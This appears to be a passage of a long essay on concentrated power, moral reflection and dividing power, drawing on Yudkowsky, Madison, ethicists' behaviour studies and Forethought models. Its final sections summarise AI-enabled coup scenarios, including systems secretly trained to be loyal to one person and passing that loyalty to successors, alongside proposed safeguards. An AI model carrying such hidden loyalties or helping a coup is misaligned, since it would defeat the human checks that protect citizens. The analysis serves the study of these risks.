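Yudkowsky refused to write in a bill of rights, although he worried that perhaps only 20 percent of people are nice, or would become nice on reflection. Without such a bill, the other 80 percent might let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them, since none of the people deciding would suffer. Yudkowsky thought a programmer who ruled this out in advance would be taking over the world. He also expected to get at least three rights wrong if he wrote down ten himself. He was willing to allow an off switch, perhaps held by a "Last Judge" who could look at the outcome and reject it but not change it.

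### Would everyone arrive at the same place?

Part of the hope for agreement comes from biology. A complicated mental capacity, such as sympathy or guilt, presumably needs many genes working together. If it needed ten, and each occurred independently in half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, so natural selection would have little chance to build the capacity. Yudkowsky argued in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) that humans must therefore share nearly all their complex mental machinery. Perhaps people with the same machinery would reach similar conclusions once they corrected their mistakes.

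People with the same inborn moral capacities can still develop different moralities. Everyone is born able to learn a language, but some children grow up speaking Finnish and others Tamil, and reflection would not lead them to a single language. Morality is less arbitrary than language, since people nearly everywhere approve of courage and of returning favours. But agreement on a few general goods may not be enough to lead people to a single morality.

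An online essay, *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, proposes defining human values by the moral intuitions that evolution gave us, partly because nobody knows whether Yudkowsky's extrapolation has a single end point. On its account, these intuitions rank some outcomes clearly and others hardly at all. Nearly everyone would put human extinction below each of ten peaceful but very different futures. If people share no intuition about how to rank the ten, all of the more than 3.6 million possible orders fit our common nature equally well.

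Carlsmith accepts that humans have similar bodies, genes, brains and upbringings, but says nobody has shown that these similarities are enough to make people converge on reflection. He calls the claim that they would a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". His doubts draw on a difference between beliefs and goals that Yudkowsky uses to explain why AI systems might go wrong. An engineer with false beliefs about bridges will eventually see one fall down, but nothing comparable happens to someone who cares about the wrong things. There are countless ways to make conflicting goals consistent, and the one a person settles on could depend on where they started.

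Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, compares reflection to a long walk. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres can't be more than twenty metres apart. If they each walk 100 miles in directions that differ by only ten degrees, they will be about 17 miles apart. On this view, people agree as much as they do today partly because hardly anyone has reflected very far. But the comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers to the same destination, which is the point in dispute.

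For Moorhouse and MacAskill, success requires most people with power to agree, to be right, and to care enough to act on it. The argument against expecting all three depends on whether moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks.

If moral truths exist, careful thinkers might all discover them, just as they might all discover the same mathematics. But the truth would probably strike most people as weird, and they might not want to live by it. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely believe an act is wrong without being at least somewhat reluctant to do it. If so, people who like their lives as they are have a reason not to find out what is right. Others think a person can accept a moral truth and feel no motivation to act on it, in which case everyone might agree about what is right and carry on as before.

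If no such moral truths exist, people can reflect only by the methods they happen to favour. Some trust their gut feelings over any theory, while others give up a strong feeling if a simple theory contradicts it. People also differ in whether they are willing to end up with values they would now find bizarre or stop as soon as the conclusions seem strange. None of them is making a mistake, so better information would not bring them to agree.

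This is a good argument against expecting people to agree on the best possible future, which is Moorhouse and MacAskill's question. Preventing oppression requires much less agreement. Two people who will never agree on which pleasures are best could both conclude that nobody should burn heretics. Many persecutors have relied on false claims about witches or plots, which better information might correct. So reflection could plausibly remove some of the worst dangers of great power, even if people still disagreed widely about what to do with the galaxies.

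### Agreeing on the same mistake

Shared biology could also lead everyone to the same wrong answer. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) explain the worry with a thought experiment. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Baobabs might still be native to Australia, but you no longer have any reason to think so. If everyone you know took the same pill, their agreement shouldn't reassure you.

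Natural selection may have favoured values that helped our ancestors survive and have children, whether or not those values were correct. Someone who learns that he favours his own group because groups that stuck together won more fights may begin to doubt that outsiders matter less. Dale and Saad point out that this could affect any plan to follow what people would want on reflection, because fully informed people would know where their values came from. It might even justify ignoring the preferences of people whose outlook rests entirely on hostility between groups.

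Evolution can explain love for one's children and compassion as well as tribal feelings, so it is hard to know which feelings to discount on those grounds. Dale and Saad worry that an AI trained to discount tribal feelings might go on to discard warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family. In its most ambitious form, the argument from evolution undermines every value we have, including any we might use to choose replacements. Dale and Saad think it is safer to change too little than too much, since a later generation can correct most errors but not an irreversible catastrophe. A ruler who followed this advice would hesitate before acting on any new moral discovery, but he would also be slower to give up his prejudices.

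### People who reflect for a living

Nobody can observe people who have reflected for a million years, but researchers can study ethics professors, who think about right and wrong for a living. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust investigated whether these professors behave better than their colleagues. For a study published in 2014, they surveyed several hundred American professors, including ethicists, other philosophers and professors from other departments. They asked about voting, giving to charity, donating blood, keeping in touch with one's mother and eating meat. They also checked some of the conduct directly, for example by sending the professors emails that seemed to come from students and counting the replies.

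Overall, the ethicists behaved no better than the others. Their opinions and conduct differed especially clearly in what they said about eating mammals, such as cows and pigs.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought it morally bad to eat their meat regularly | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Had eaten some at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating this meat, but the difference in what they had eaten was small enough to be chance. When Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries, they too found that ethicists behaved no better on most questions. On meat, however, ethicists both condemned eating it more and reported eating less of it.

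These results don't show that reflection is useless. Ethicists might have behaved worse in another career, and many work on abstract questions with little bearing on their daily lives. Schwitzgebel suspects that most people aim to be about as good as those around them, so an ethicist who concludes that nearly everyone is doing something wrong may feel free to keep doing it. If he is right, a dictator who compared himself with other dictators could feel little guilt.

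Schwitzgebel got a more encouraging result in a 2020 study with the philosophers Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer. They assigned 1,332 students in large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read one article, joined a 50-minute discussion and could also watch a short video. Later, 43 percent of the students assigned to the meat topic agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29 percent of those assigned to the charity topic.

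The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52 percent of the meals (purchases of at least $4.99) bought by each group contained meat. Afterwards, this fell to 45 percent among students who had studied meat and did not change among the others. A second study, which compared students who took the class with students who did not, found a similar drop.

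So argument can change behaviour, at least for a while and when the sacrifice is small, though most of the meat-eating continued. The students also had easy alternatives on the same menu, whereas a ruler who became convinced that his rule was unjust would have to give up far more.

### Would a ruler think it over?

The students had a teacher who could set their reading, but a ruler can dismiss his teacher. The philosopher Seneca taught the Roman emperor Nero as a boy and advised him in his early years on the throne, and Nero later ordered him to kill himself. Marcus Aurelius, a later emperor, chose to reflect on how to live well, and his private notes on the subject are still in print. Historians usually count him among the better emperors. But he had taken up philosophy long before he ruled, and he still governed an empire that depended on conquest and slavery.

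In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish between wanting to do particular things that one believes are good and wanting to do whatever is good. For example, a woman who wants to help the poor might carry on even if she learned that something else was better. Only the second motive gives people a reason to question their aims, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think few people have much of it. Most people would probably dismiss the idea of open-ended moral reflection, or would find the person they might become alien and unwelcome.

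Their example is a birthday present for your partner. You may suspect that after countless years of reflection you would no longer put your partner's interests above everyone else's, and would spend the money on strangers. Few people would cancel the present for that reason. They also point out that politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is mistaken. A ruler with superhumanly intelligent advisers might do the same. Even if he let them argue with him, he could find some of their reasons as hard to follow as a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC would find the case for online privacy.

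Moorhouse and MacAskill were surprised by how many readers of their drafts thought that even a global dictator would probably work out what was good and pursue it. One reason for thinking so is that very rich people run out of things to want for themselves. But most of the world's billionaires still want their money for other things, even though they are richer than nearly any king in history. Together they own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that return.

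Yudkowsky offered an argument for why someone with power might accept extrapolation anyway. He imagined al-Qaeda terrorists who are about to build a superhuman AI and sincerely fear ruining the future of Islam. They wonder what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew in the same position. Telling him to follow the Quran would be pointless, because he would refuse. They would do better to tell him not to trust his present opinions and to ask what all of humanity would want if it knew more. They realise he would give them the same advice and decide to follow it.

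The argument works only on people who think they might be wrong. Yudkowsky also imagined a man called Dennis who believes he ought to own the world, and the argument gives him no reason to change his mind. Even the terrorists accept partly because they expect everyone to embrace Islam after enough reflection, while the atheist expects the opposite. Whoever turned out to be wrong would be tempted to use the off switch.

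Yudkowsky expected even a good outcome to shock people who saw it in advance. Many Americans of 1800 would have been appalled by the America of 2000, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A ruler who insisted on seeing the outcome before committing to it might therefore reject it *because* it corrected his mistakes. Others could make him commit only while they still had some power over him.

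### The expanding circle

Even if individuals seldom reach better values through reflection, societies may still improve over generations. In 1869 the Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky described how concern for others spreads from the family to a class, a nation, all humanity and finally animals. Singer took up this idea in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He accepted that human altruism began as help for relatives and people who might return the favour, but argued that reasoning extended it beyond them.

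Singer's argument starts with someone who has to justify his conduct to his group. Nobody else would accept "it suits me" as a reason, so he has to find one that would apply equally if he changed places with a neighbour. That means treating his own interests as no more important than his neighbour's. But a listener can then ask why the interests of the whole group should matter more than those of the next group. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator because a person may step onto it just to win an argument with his neighbours and find that it takes him further than he meant to go.

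People can get off the escalator. Slave owners may fully understand the argument and ignore it, and someone who never has to justify himself need not step on at all. This is a serious difficulty for Singer's theory when applied to great power, because a ruler whom nobody can challenge doesn't have to give anyone reasons.

The abolition of slavery, votes for women and laws against cruelty to animals all fit Singer's account. But the Forethought essay gives reasons not to rely on the trend. We judge past values by our own, which came out of that history, so we should expect history to seem to lead towards them. If the democracies had lost the Second World War and the Cold War, people today might admire obedience more than freedom. Victims of discrimination often won their rights by organising, striking and arguing. The chickens that people now kill, about 200 million a day, cannot do these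 things.

Some moral change has also come from pressure rather than argument. In the nineteenth century the Mormon Church taught that men should take several wives. The United States government pressed it hard to stop, and in 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against new plural marriages. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. People can come to believe sincerely in a rule that outsiders forced on their ancestors. But this change required a government stronger than the Church, and no one would be strong enough to put such pressure on a supreme ruler.

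### When the circle shrinks

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell tried to explain in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) why concern for outsiders grows in some periods and collapses in others. They compare people to water fleas, which grow protective spines if they develop in water containing chemical traces of a predator. They argue that humans similarly become hostile to outsiders when they grow up among signs of danger, such as infectious disease, scarce food or attacks by other groups, and that people can adopt a more inclusive morality when life is safe and prosperous.

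This theory explains reversals as well as progress. A war or an epidemic can make a tolerant society intolerant again. False reports of danger can do the same, and they are much easier to arrange. The Nazis described Jews as parasites and plotters, which made many Germans feel under attack by people who posed no threat to them.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. In the Global Universalism Survey, people in rich countries were no more willing than people in poor ones to share money equally with strangers, although people in rich countries are much safer. Buchanan and Powell could answer that inclusion means recognising outsiders' basic rights, not giving them as much as we would give a friend.

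*Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, reports that countries' values grew further apart between 1981 and 2022, based on World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries. They diverged most on tolerance and self-expression, and especially between rich Western countries and the rest, though neighbouring countries became more alike. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite the same survey as a reason for thinking that values have been converging on those of liberal democracies, but they doubt that the trend would last.

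Countries' values can grow further apart without getting worse in any of them. Suppose that on a ten-point scale of tolerance one country moves from 2 to 3 and another from 3 to 8. Both have become more tolerant, but the gap between them has grown from 1 point to 5. Forty years of trade, travel and television did not close the gap, though a believer in progress could say that the slower country will catch up. If the two countries were rivals for great power, each would find the other's values more alien than before.

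An absolute ruler can speed up this kind of change. Maria Theresa of Austria expelled the Jews from Prague in 1744. After she died in 1780, her son Joseph II gave Protestants and Jews new freedoms, against the wishes of many of his subjects. But he already disagreed with his mother before he took over, so the progress came from a change of ruler, which would be impossible under a ruler who never died. Such a ruler could also imprison campaigners and decide what schools taught, and if Buchanan and Powell are right, he could keep his people intolerant just by keeping them afraid.

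Security might improve a ruler, since someone with no enemies to fear would be living in the conditions that Buchanan and Powell think favour inclusion. However, their theory is largely about the conditions in which people grow up and the cultures they build together. A man who had spent thirty years fighting for supreme power would keep the habits of those years, and he might go on suspecting plots long after the threat was gone.

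### Drugs for better people

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, also philosophers, think societies don't have time to wait. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that common-sense morality suits the conditions in which it evolved, when people lived in small groups and had only simple tools. A person could then harm or help only a few others, most of whom he knew, and he had no reason to develop strong feelings about distant strangers or the next century.

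Several familiar moral attitudes make sense in that setting. We feel much more responsible for harm we cause than for harm we fail to prevent, and less responsible when many people contribute to the result. A thousand suffering children don't move us a thousand times as much as one does. With modern technology, these attitudes let us warm the climate together without anyone feeling guilty, and let us leave strangers to die when we could easily save them.

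Persson and Savulescu also argue that it is generally easier to do harm than good. Almost any driver could kill several people in the next few minutes by steering into a crowd, but hardly anyone could save that many as quickly. As weapons improve, fewer people are needed to cause a disaster. If a billion people could make a weapon that could kill everyone, and one in a million of them were willing to use it, that would be a thousand people. Making humanity slightly nicer on average would not be enough to prevent such a disaster.

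They propose supplementing moral education with biomedical treatment. They believe altruism and the sense of justice have a partly biological basis, so drugs or genetic changes might strengthen them. They admitted that no suitable treatment existed and called for research.

The early candidates were not very promising. In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave volunteers the antidepressant citalopram. They became less willing to approve of killing one person to save several, and they refused fewer unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Whether that made them better people depends on one's moral theory. The same year, Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported that the hormone oxytocin made men more trusting and cooperative towards members of their own group, which could make parochialism worse. A large replication in 2020 failed to confirm a famous earlier finding that oxytocin increases trust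 in general.

The British philosopher John Harris objected that such treatment would threaten freedom. He quoted Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man able to stand but "free to fall". If a drug made wrongdoing impossible, Harris argued, doing right would no longer be a virtue. He also thought that morality requires judgement, which a general increase in kindness cannot supply. If a drug made someone unable to bear violence, for example, that person could not hit an attacker to save a child. In his view, reason and education have done far more to reduce prejudice than any drug is likely to.

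Persson and Savulescu replied that some people are already too kind to consider murder, and nobody thinks they lack freedom. In a 2012 article they went further and imagined a "God Machine", a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and changes a person's mind just before he commits a terrible crime. They thought preventing such crimes could be worth some loss of freedom. The ethics professors are also a problem for Harris's view, since a career of moral reasoning seems to have changed their opinions more than their behaviour. But his point about judgement still holds, because a missionary who took children from their parents would not have realised he was wrong just by feeling more sympathy.

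Buchanan and Powell argue that if people become parochial in response to danger, parochialism is not a fixed defect that only biological intervention can repair. Abolition and the modern idea of human rights spread among people with the same genes as their intolerant ancestors. Buchanan and Powell don't rule out drugs, but they think changes in institutions and living conditions have a much better record. A drug that increased sympathy might do little good in a society where people still grew up under threat.

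The treatment Persson and Savulescu discussed would have had to reach nearly everyone, but if only a few people held great power, only those few would have to take it. Getting them to agree would be harder. Gandhi would have refused a pill that made him want to kill people, because he didn't want people to die. A sadist has a similar reason to refuse a pill that would make him kind, since he would stop doing what he now enjoys.

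People sometimes want to change their own desires. Dale and Saad mention addicts who seek help and believers who try to rid themselves of worldly wishes. Like Fred, a ruler who was ashamed of his hatreds might gladly take the pill. The hardest case is a ruler who is proud of his zeal, because he would think he was already good.

Persson and Savulescu saw that the people who most need treatment are the least likely to want it. In 2008 they concluded that a safe and effective treatment should be compulsory, like education or fluoride in drinking water. But rulers usually decide what is compulsory, so a ruler could exempt himself and give his subjects something that made them trusting and obedient. Whoever controlled the God Machine would also have more power than any king.

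Other people could require treatment only before someone gained supreme power, as a condition of gaining it. They would have to agree on which traits to strengthen and trust whoever made the drug. Unless its effects were permanent, the new ruler could stop taking it once in office.

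## Is it safer to divide power among many people?

A drug that makes a ruler kinder no longer protects anyone once he stops taking it. A much older approach is to divide power among many people without trying to change their characters, so that others' welfare doesn't depend on one person's goodness.

### Ambition against ambition

The best-known defence of dividing power is *The Federalist 51*, a newspaper essay of February 1788 that urged New Yorkers to accept the proposed United States Constitution. James Madison, who probably wrote it, argued that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary", and that if angels governed men, nobody would need to control the government. Since people are not angels, he wanted rival interests to make up for "the defect of better motives".

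Madison considered elections the main control on government, but he thought experience had shown they were not enough. Each branch also needs the legal means to resist the others, and its members need personal reasons to use them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A senator who cares nothing for liberty may still fight a president who tries to take over the Senate's powers, because he would lose power himself.

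Rivals can resist one another only if they are independent. A judge will hesitate to rule against politicians who can cut his salary, and an official who owes his job to the president is unlikely to defy him. Madison therefore wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others or setting their pay. He made an exception for appointing judges, partly because they hold office permanently and so soon stop feeling dependent on whoever chose them. He expected the legislature to be the strongest branch in any republic, so he wanted to split it into two chambers elected in different ways. The states and the federal government would also check each other.

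The rivals must also find it hard to collude. Madison feared that a majority united by an interest or a religion would oppress everyone else. He thought a hereditary king would be an unreliable protector of the minority, because the king might side with the majority or oppress both. He preferred a country so large and varied that an unjust majority would seldom form. A sect with 60 percent of the people can persecute the rest without help. If there are instead ten sects of equal size, persecuting one of them takes an alliance of at least six, and each of the six has to consider that it could be the next victim.

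Party loyalty, which also worried Hume, weakens this scheme. If a senator's career depends on a president from his own party, his ambition may lead him to give the president more power. A common enemy can have the same effect, since people who fear an attack often want their leaders to act quickly.

Mutual checks also protect mainly those who already have some power. The 1790 census counted nearly 700,000 slaves in the United States, and Madison owned slaves. The country had many different interests and sects, but slaves could not vote, so no faction needed them as allies. Foreigners killed by democracies also had no vote in those countries.

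### How many powerholders?

Madison wanted enough separate groups to prevent oppression. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* has the more ambitious aim of estimating how many people should share power for the future to be nearly as good as it could be. It uses the term *powerholder* for anyone with a real say in how the future goes.

In its main model, a few people are "bodhisattvas", named after the Buddhist figures who devote themselves to the good of all beings. They have the right values and want to fill the universe with flourishing lives. A few others are rivals, who want the same resources for something incompatible, such as keeping space empty or filling it with copies of themselves. Everyone else is easygoing. Once they have a good life in the Milky Way, they care little about distant galaxies.

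The model supposes that powerholders buy galaxies at auction after AI has caused an explosion of technological progress. The easygoing compete for the nearby ones, and the bodhisattvas and rivals divide the rest. With *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, all equally rich, the share of the possible value that the future achieves is

*B* / (*R* + *B*)

Let *p* be the share of people who are bodhisattvas, *q* the share who are rivals and *N* the number of powerholders. The chance that the powerholders include at least one bodhisattva or rival is 1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*. When they do, bodhisattvas will on average make up *p*/(*p* + *q*) of the two groups, so the expected value is

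(*p* / (*p* + *q*)) × (1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*)

The model then adds destroyers, who would ruin everything if they could, perhaps by setting off a physical catastrophe that spreads through space. If a share *d* of people are destroyers and any one of them can do this alone, the expected value is multiplied by about (1 − *d*)^*N*, the chance that none of the *N* people is a destroyer. The table uses an assumed share of 1 in 10,000 for bodhisattvas and the same share for rivals.

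| Powerholders | Expected value, no destroyers | Expected value, 1 destroyer in 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.002% |

At first, each additional powerholder is another chance to get a bodhisattva. Once there are plenty of bodhisattvas and rivals, adding people only makes their shares more predictable. If the population includes destroyers, adding people eventually does great harm. With these numbers, the expected value is highest, at 41 percent, with about 15,000 powerholders. A group of a million would include ten destroyers on average, and the chance of it having none is about 1 in 22,000.

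The author estimates that the best number of people to share power is between 10,000 and a million, but admits that this depends heavily on guesses. The author multiplied three guesses to estimate how common bodhisattvas are. Between 0.1 and 50 percent of people might be committed enough to doing good, 10 to 50 percent of those might reflect in the right way, and 1 to 100 percent of those who do might start from the right intuitions. The result is anywhere from 1 person in 4 to 1 in a million. The author puts the share of destroyers between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million, but calls this a wild guess. The author also thinks it unlikely that one person could destroy so much, because the others would probably see the danger and prevent it.

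If rivals were as common as 1 person in 10, the expected value could never exceed 0.1 percent, however many people shared power. The model assumes that powerholders differ from one another as much as people picked at random, but people who seized power together would probably have similar backgrounds and opinions. If 10,000 powerholders formed 100 blocs, and everyone within a bloc thought alike, they would count as only 100 people, and the expected value would fall from 43 percent to 1 percent.

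The author's best guess is that the ideal number of powerholders is higher than the model suggests, partly because the model leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the bad character of many people who seize it. The model also assumes that doubling the resources devoted to good ends makes the future twice as good. If value instead levels off as resources grow, a guaranteed half of the universe is better than an even chance of all of it or nothing, which is another reason to have many powerholders.

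The model leaves out how rulers treat their subjects, which matters most to someone worried about oppression. An easygoing dictator scores zero whether he treats his subjects kindly or tortures them, because he has no plans for distant galaxies. Suppose instead that 1 person in 100 would be a cruel ruler. A single ruler chosen at random would have a 1 percent chance of being cruel to everybody. If 10,000 people each ruled a separate territory, about 100 territories would almost certainly suffer cruelty and the other 9,900 would not. The expected number of victims is the same either way, and it falls only if the other rulers can stop the cruel ones.

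### Trading with people who disagree

Reflection probably won't bring all powerful people to the same values, so in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse also ask how much people who still disagree could achieve through compromise and trade.

The philosopher Toby Ord shows how such trade could work in *Moral Trade* (2015), using the example of two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares deeply about animals, and she gives only about $100 a year to fight poverty. Paul gives a tenth of his income to the poor, but he thinks animals don't matter morally and eats meat for convenience. They agree that he will stop eating meat if she gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Paul gives up a small convenience, and several hundred dollars a year go to the poor. Victoria roughly doubles the amount of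 animal suffering she prevents. Both think the agreement makes the world better, though neither has changed the other's mind.

Even people with opposite views can trade. Ord imagines two colleagues who are each about to give $1,000, one to a campaign for gun control and the other to a campaign against it. Their gifts would roughly cancel out. If both support the same anti-poverty charity, they can each give it their $1,000 instead, and both will prefer the result.

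Ord thinks the main obstacle to moral trade is trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul doesn't eat bacon when she is away, which she could check, and that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. The second is much harder to check, and Paul himself may not know. Moral trade can also reward bad behaviour. Someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat, hoping others will pay him to stop. A powerholder could do the same on a larger scale by threatening to do something terrible unless the others paid him.

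A bargain may also harm people who have no part in it. At the 1787 convention that drafted the United States Constitution, delegates from New England agreed to protect the slave trade for twenty years, and in return delegates from the Deep South dropped their demand for a two-thirds vote on shipping laws. The people on the slave ships had no say in the agreement. Ord expects moral trade to do more good than harm if people of all views take part, but that condition may not hold when only a few people have anything to trade.

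### Goods that everyone values a little

Suppose two people each rule a galaxy, and one cares only about pleasure while the other cares only about freedom. Even if they made a trade that left both galaxies nearly perfect by both standards, each would get only about twice as much of what they value. In *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), MacAskill, Davidson and Mia Taylor of Forethought argue that large groups could gain far more by pooling resources for something that all of them value slightly.

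They give an example with $100 trillion and 10 billion people. Each person's satisfaction is

√*x* + 0.025*y* + 0.000000000005*g*

where *x* is what she spends on her own comforts, *y* is what she spends on a private project, such as simulated copies of herself, and *g* is what everyone together spends on a shared good, such as new civilisations full of happy people. She values a dollar for her private project 5 billion times as much as a dollar for the shared good.

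| | Comforts | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person owns everything | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion equal owners, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion equal owners, acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When people act together, each dollar one person gives brings $10 billion to the shared good, which adds 0.05 to her satisfaction. Spending the dollar on her private project would add 0.025. With $10,000 each, people reach a satisfaction of 260 if they act alone and 505 if they act together.

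But anyone who kept her money while the others paid would reach 755. So everyone is tempted to cheat, and if everyone does, they all go back to 260. Governments usually solve this problem with compulsory taxes. MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor had hoped that advanced technology would let people solve it by voluntary contract, but they found this surprisingly difficult. They tentatively recommend sharing power widely under a government that can tax people for goods they vote for, and they warn against a world of millions of independent states.

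They are unsure of this conclusion because it depends on what preferences people will have. With some plausible preferences, spreading wealth more widely would *reduce* spending on the shared good. People might also share a wish for something bad. If 10 billion people each had a faint wish to see heretics suffer, by the same calculation they would spend $99 trillion on making heretics suffer. Madison's worry about unjust majorities would therefore still apply to a society that was very good at acting together.

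### Arguing with equals

A dictator whose companions all depend on him may never hear a serious objection to his values, whereas powerholders who don't depend on one another are freer to disagree openly. Forethought's article on moral diversity predicts that most of this benefit would come from increasing the number of powerholders from one to between 10 and 100, or from adding a second group with a different ideology. But the powerholders would have to spend time together rather than retreat to friends and AI systems that flattered them.

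Dividing power among more people could help by including some with rare but important moral insights, who might persuade the others, especially if they had enough resources to develop their ideas. The philosophers C. Thi Nguyen and Olivia Bailey make a related argument about ordinary societies. Nguyen's outline of their *Moral Diversity and the Division of Moral Labor* (2025) contrasts the fighter for justice with the kind, empathetic person, and suggests that a society may do better with both. In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), Schwitzgebel describes another part of their case, which is that some people develop unusual moral visions. Most of these are mistaken, but people later recognise a few as advances, as they did with the views of the first opponents of slavery.

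Disagreement doesn't always make people think harder. Skitka's research on moral convictions suggests that powerful people who despised one another might learn very little from meeting. Slaves had good arguments against slavery long before slave owners listened, so it also matters whether the others can ignore the person with the insight.

### More rulers, more dangers

The argument against dividing power is that every additional ruler could start a war or cause a disaster. Ten independent powers form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If each pair had a 1 in 1,000 chance of going to war in a given year, independently of the rest, ten powers would have about a 4 percent chance of a war that year, while a hundred would almost certainly have one. Real states have little reason to fight most others, and wars between small powers kill fewer people. But if each power had weapons that could destroy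 the world, adding more powers would greatly increase the danger.

Whether dividing power makes a catastrophe more likely depends on whether each person can act alone or several must agree. Suppose each of ten people has a 5 percent chance of wanting to launch a devastating attack. If one of them ruled alone, the chance of an attack would be 5 percent. If any of the ten could launch it, the chance would be 40 percent. If six had to agree, the chance would be about 1 in 360,000, but this assumes they decide independently, and a panic or a skilful liar could sway all ten at once.

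This favours making dangerous decisions jointly, but giving every participant a veto can go too far. In the Polish-Lithuanian parliament of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, a single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign powers bribed deputies to do so. By 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves.

Some people conclude that the world needs one supreme authority. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defined a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control things like taxes and territory. It could also end arms races and stop rival groups from using up the resources of space as they compete to claim them first. Bostrom thought life from Earth would probably form a singleton eventually.

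He also saw that with a singleton, "all the eggs are in one basket". When one state among many becomes oppressive or ruinously inefficient, its people can emigrate or try to copy a better-run neighbour, and other states may overtake it or invade. Under a singleton, people would have nowhere to go and nobody outside could intervene. A singleton with good enough surveillance or mind control might last forever.

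But a singleton need not be a dictatorship. Bostrom counts a democratic world republic as one, and says it could contain many groups with their own goals. Power could therefore be divided within a singleton, much as Madison's plan put a common government over the thirteen American states and divided power inside it. A world government on this pattern could prevent wars between its parts while its branches and regions checked one another. If those internal checks failed, though, no outside power could restore them.

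### Ruling without soldiers

Internal checks eventually depend on people who refuse to obey. In August 1991, Communist hardliners in Moscow put the Soviet president under house arrest and sent tanks into the city. Elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal doesn't always work. In Beijing in 1989, a general refused to lead his troops against the protesters, but the government imprisoned him and used other officers. Still, anyone planning a coup has had to worry about how many people would refuse.

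Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that if advanced AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group that controls them could take over a country without persuading many people to help. A president might have military robots built to obey only him. Someone at an AI company might secretly train its systems to be loyal to him. If governments and armies came to rely on those systems, he could use them against the state. The systems might also pass their loyalty on to successors they helped to build. A few people might also keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup, break into computers or design weapons.

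None of this requires anyone to abolish a parliament or a court. Madison gave each branch the means to resist, but those means are mostly votes and rulings that somebody has to enforce. If a court declares an order illegal, a human officer may refuse to carry it out, but a machine that obeys only the president would carry it out anyway.

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein generally expect liberal institutions to cope well with advanced AI. But according to a summary in Forethought's newsletter *ForeWord* (July 2026), they think AI could make autocracies more competitive, because a ruler with loyal AI officials and soldiers would not need a coalition of human supporters. Selectorate theory implies that such a ruler would have little reason to provide for anyone else.

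Forethought's model suggests that a takeover by a very small group would be much worse than a gradual concentration of wealth. With its example numbers and no destroyers, reducing the number of powerholders from a million to 10,000 lowers the expected value from 50 to 43 percent, and reducing it further to ten lowers the expected value to 0.1 percent. Ten people who had planned a coup together would probably also be too alike to challenge one another's values.

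Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend safeguards that resemble Madison's. Developers should train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and outside experts should check them for hidden loyalties. More than one group should have access to the most powerful systems, so that no group can surprise the rest. For example, an army might buy its AI from several suppliers so that no single company could control all of it.

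An AI system that reliably refused illegal orders could be a stronger check on rulers than a human soldier, because nobody could frighten it or threaten its family. But someone has to decide which orders it should refuse and be able to verify that it would refuse them. People who want such safeguards will have to secure them while rulers still depend on human soldiers and officials.
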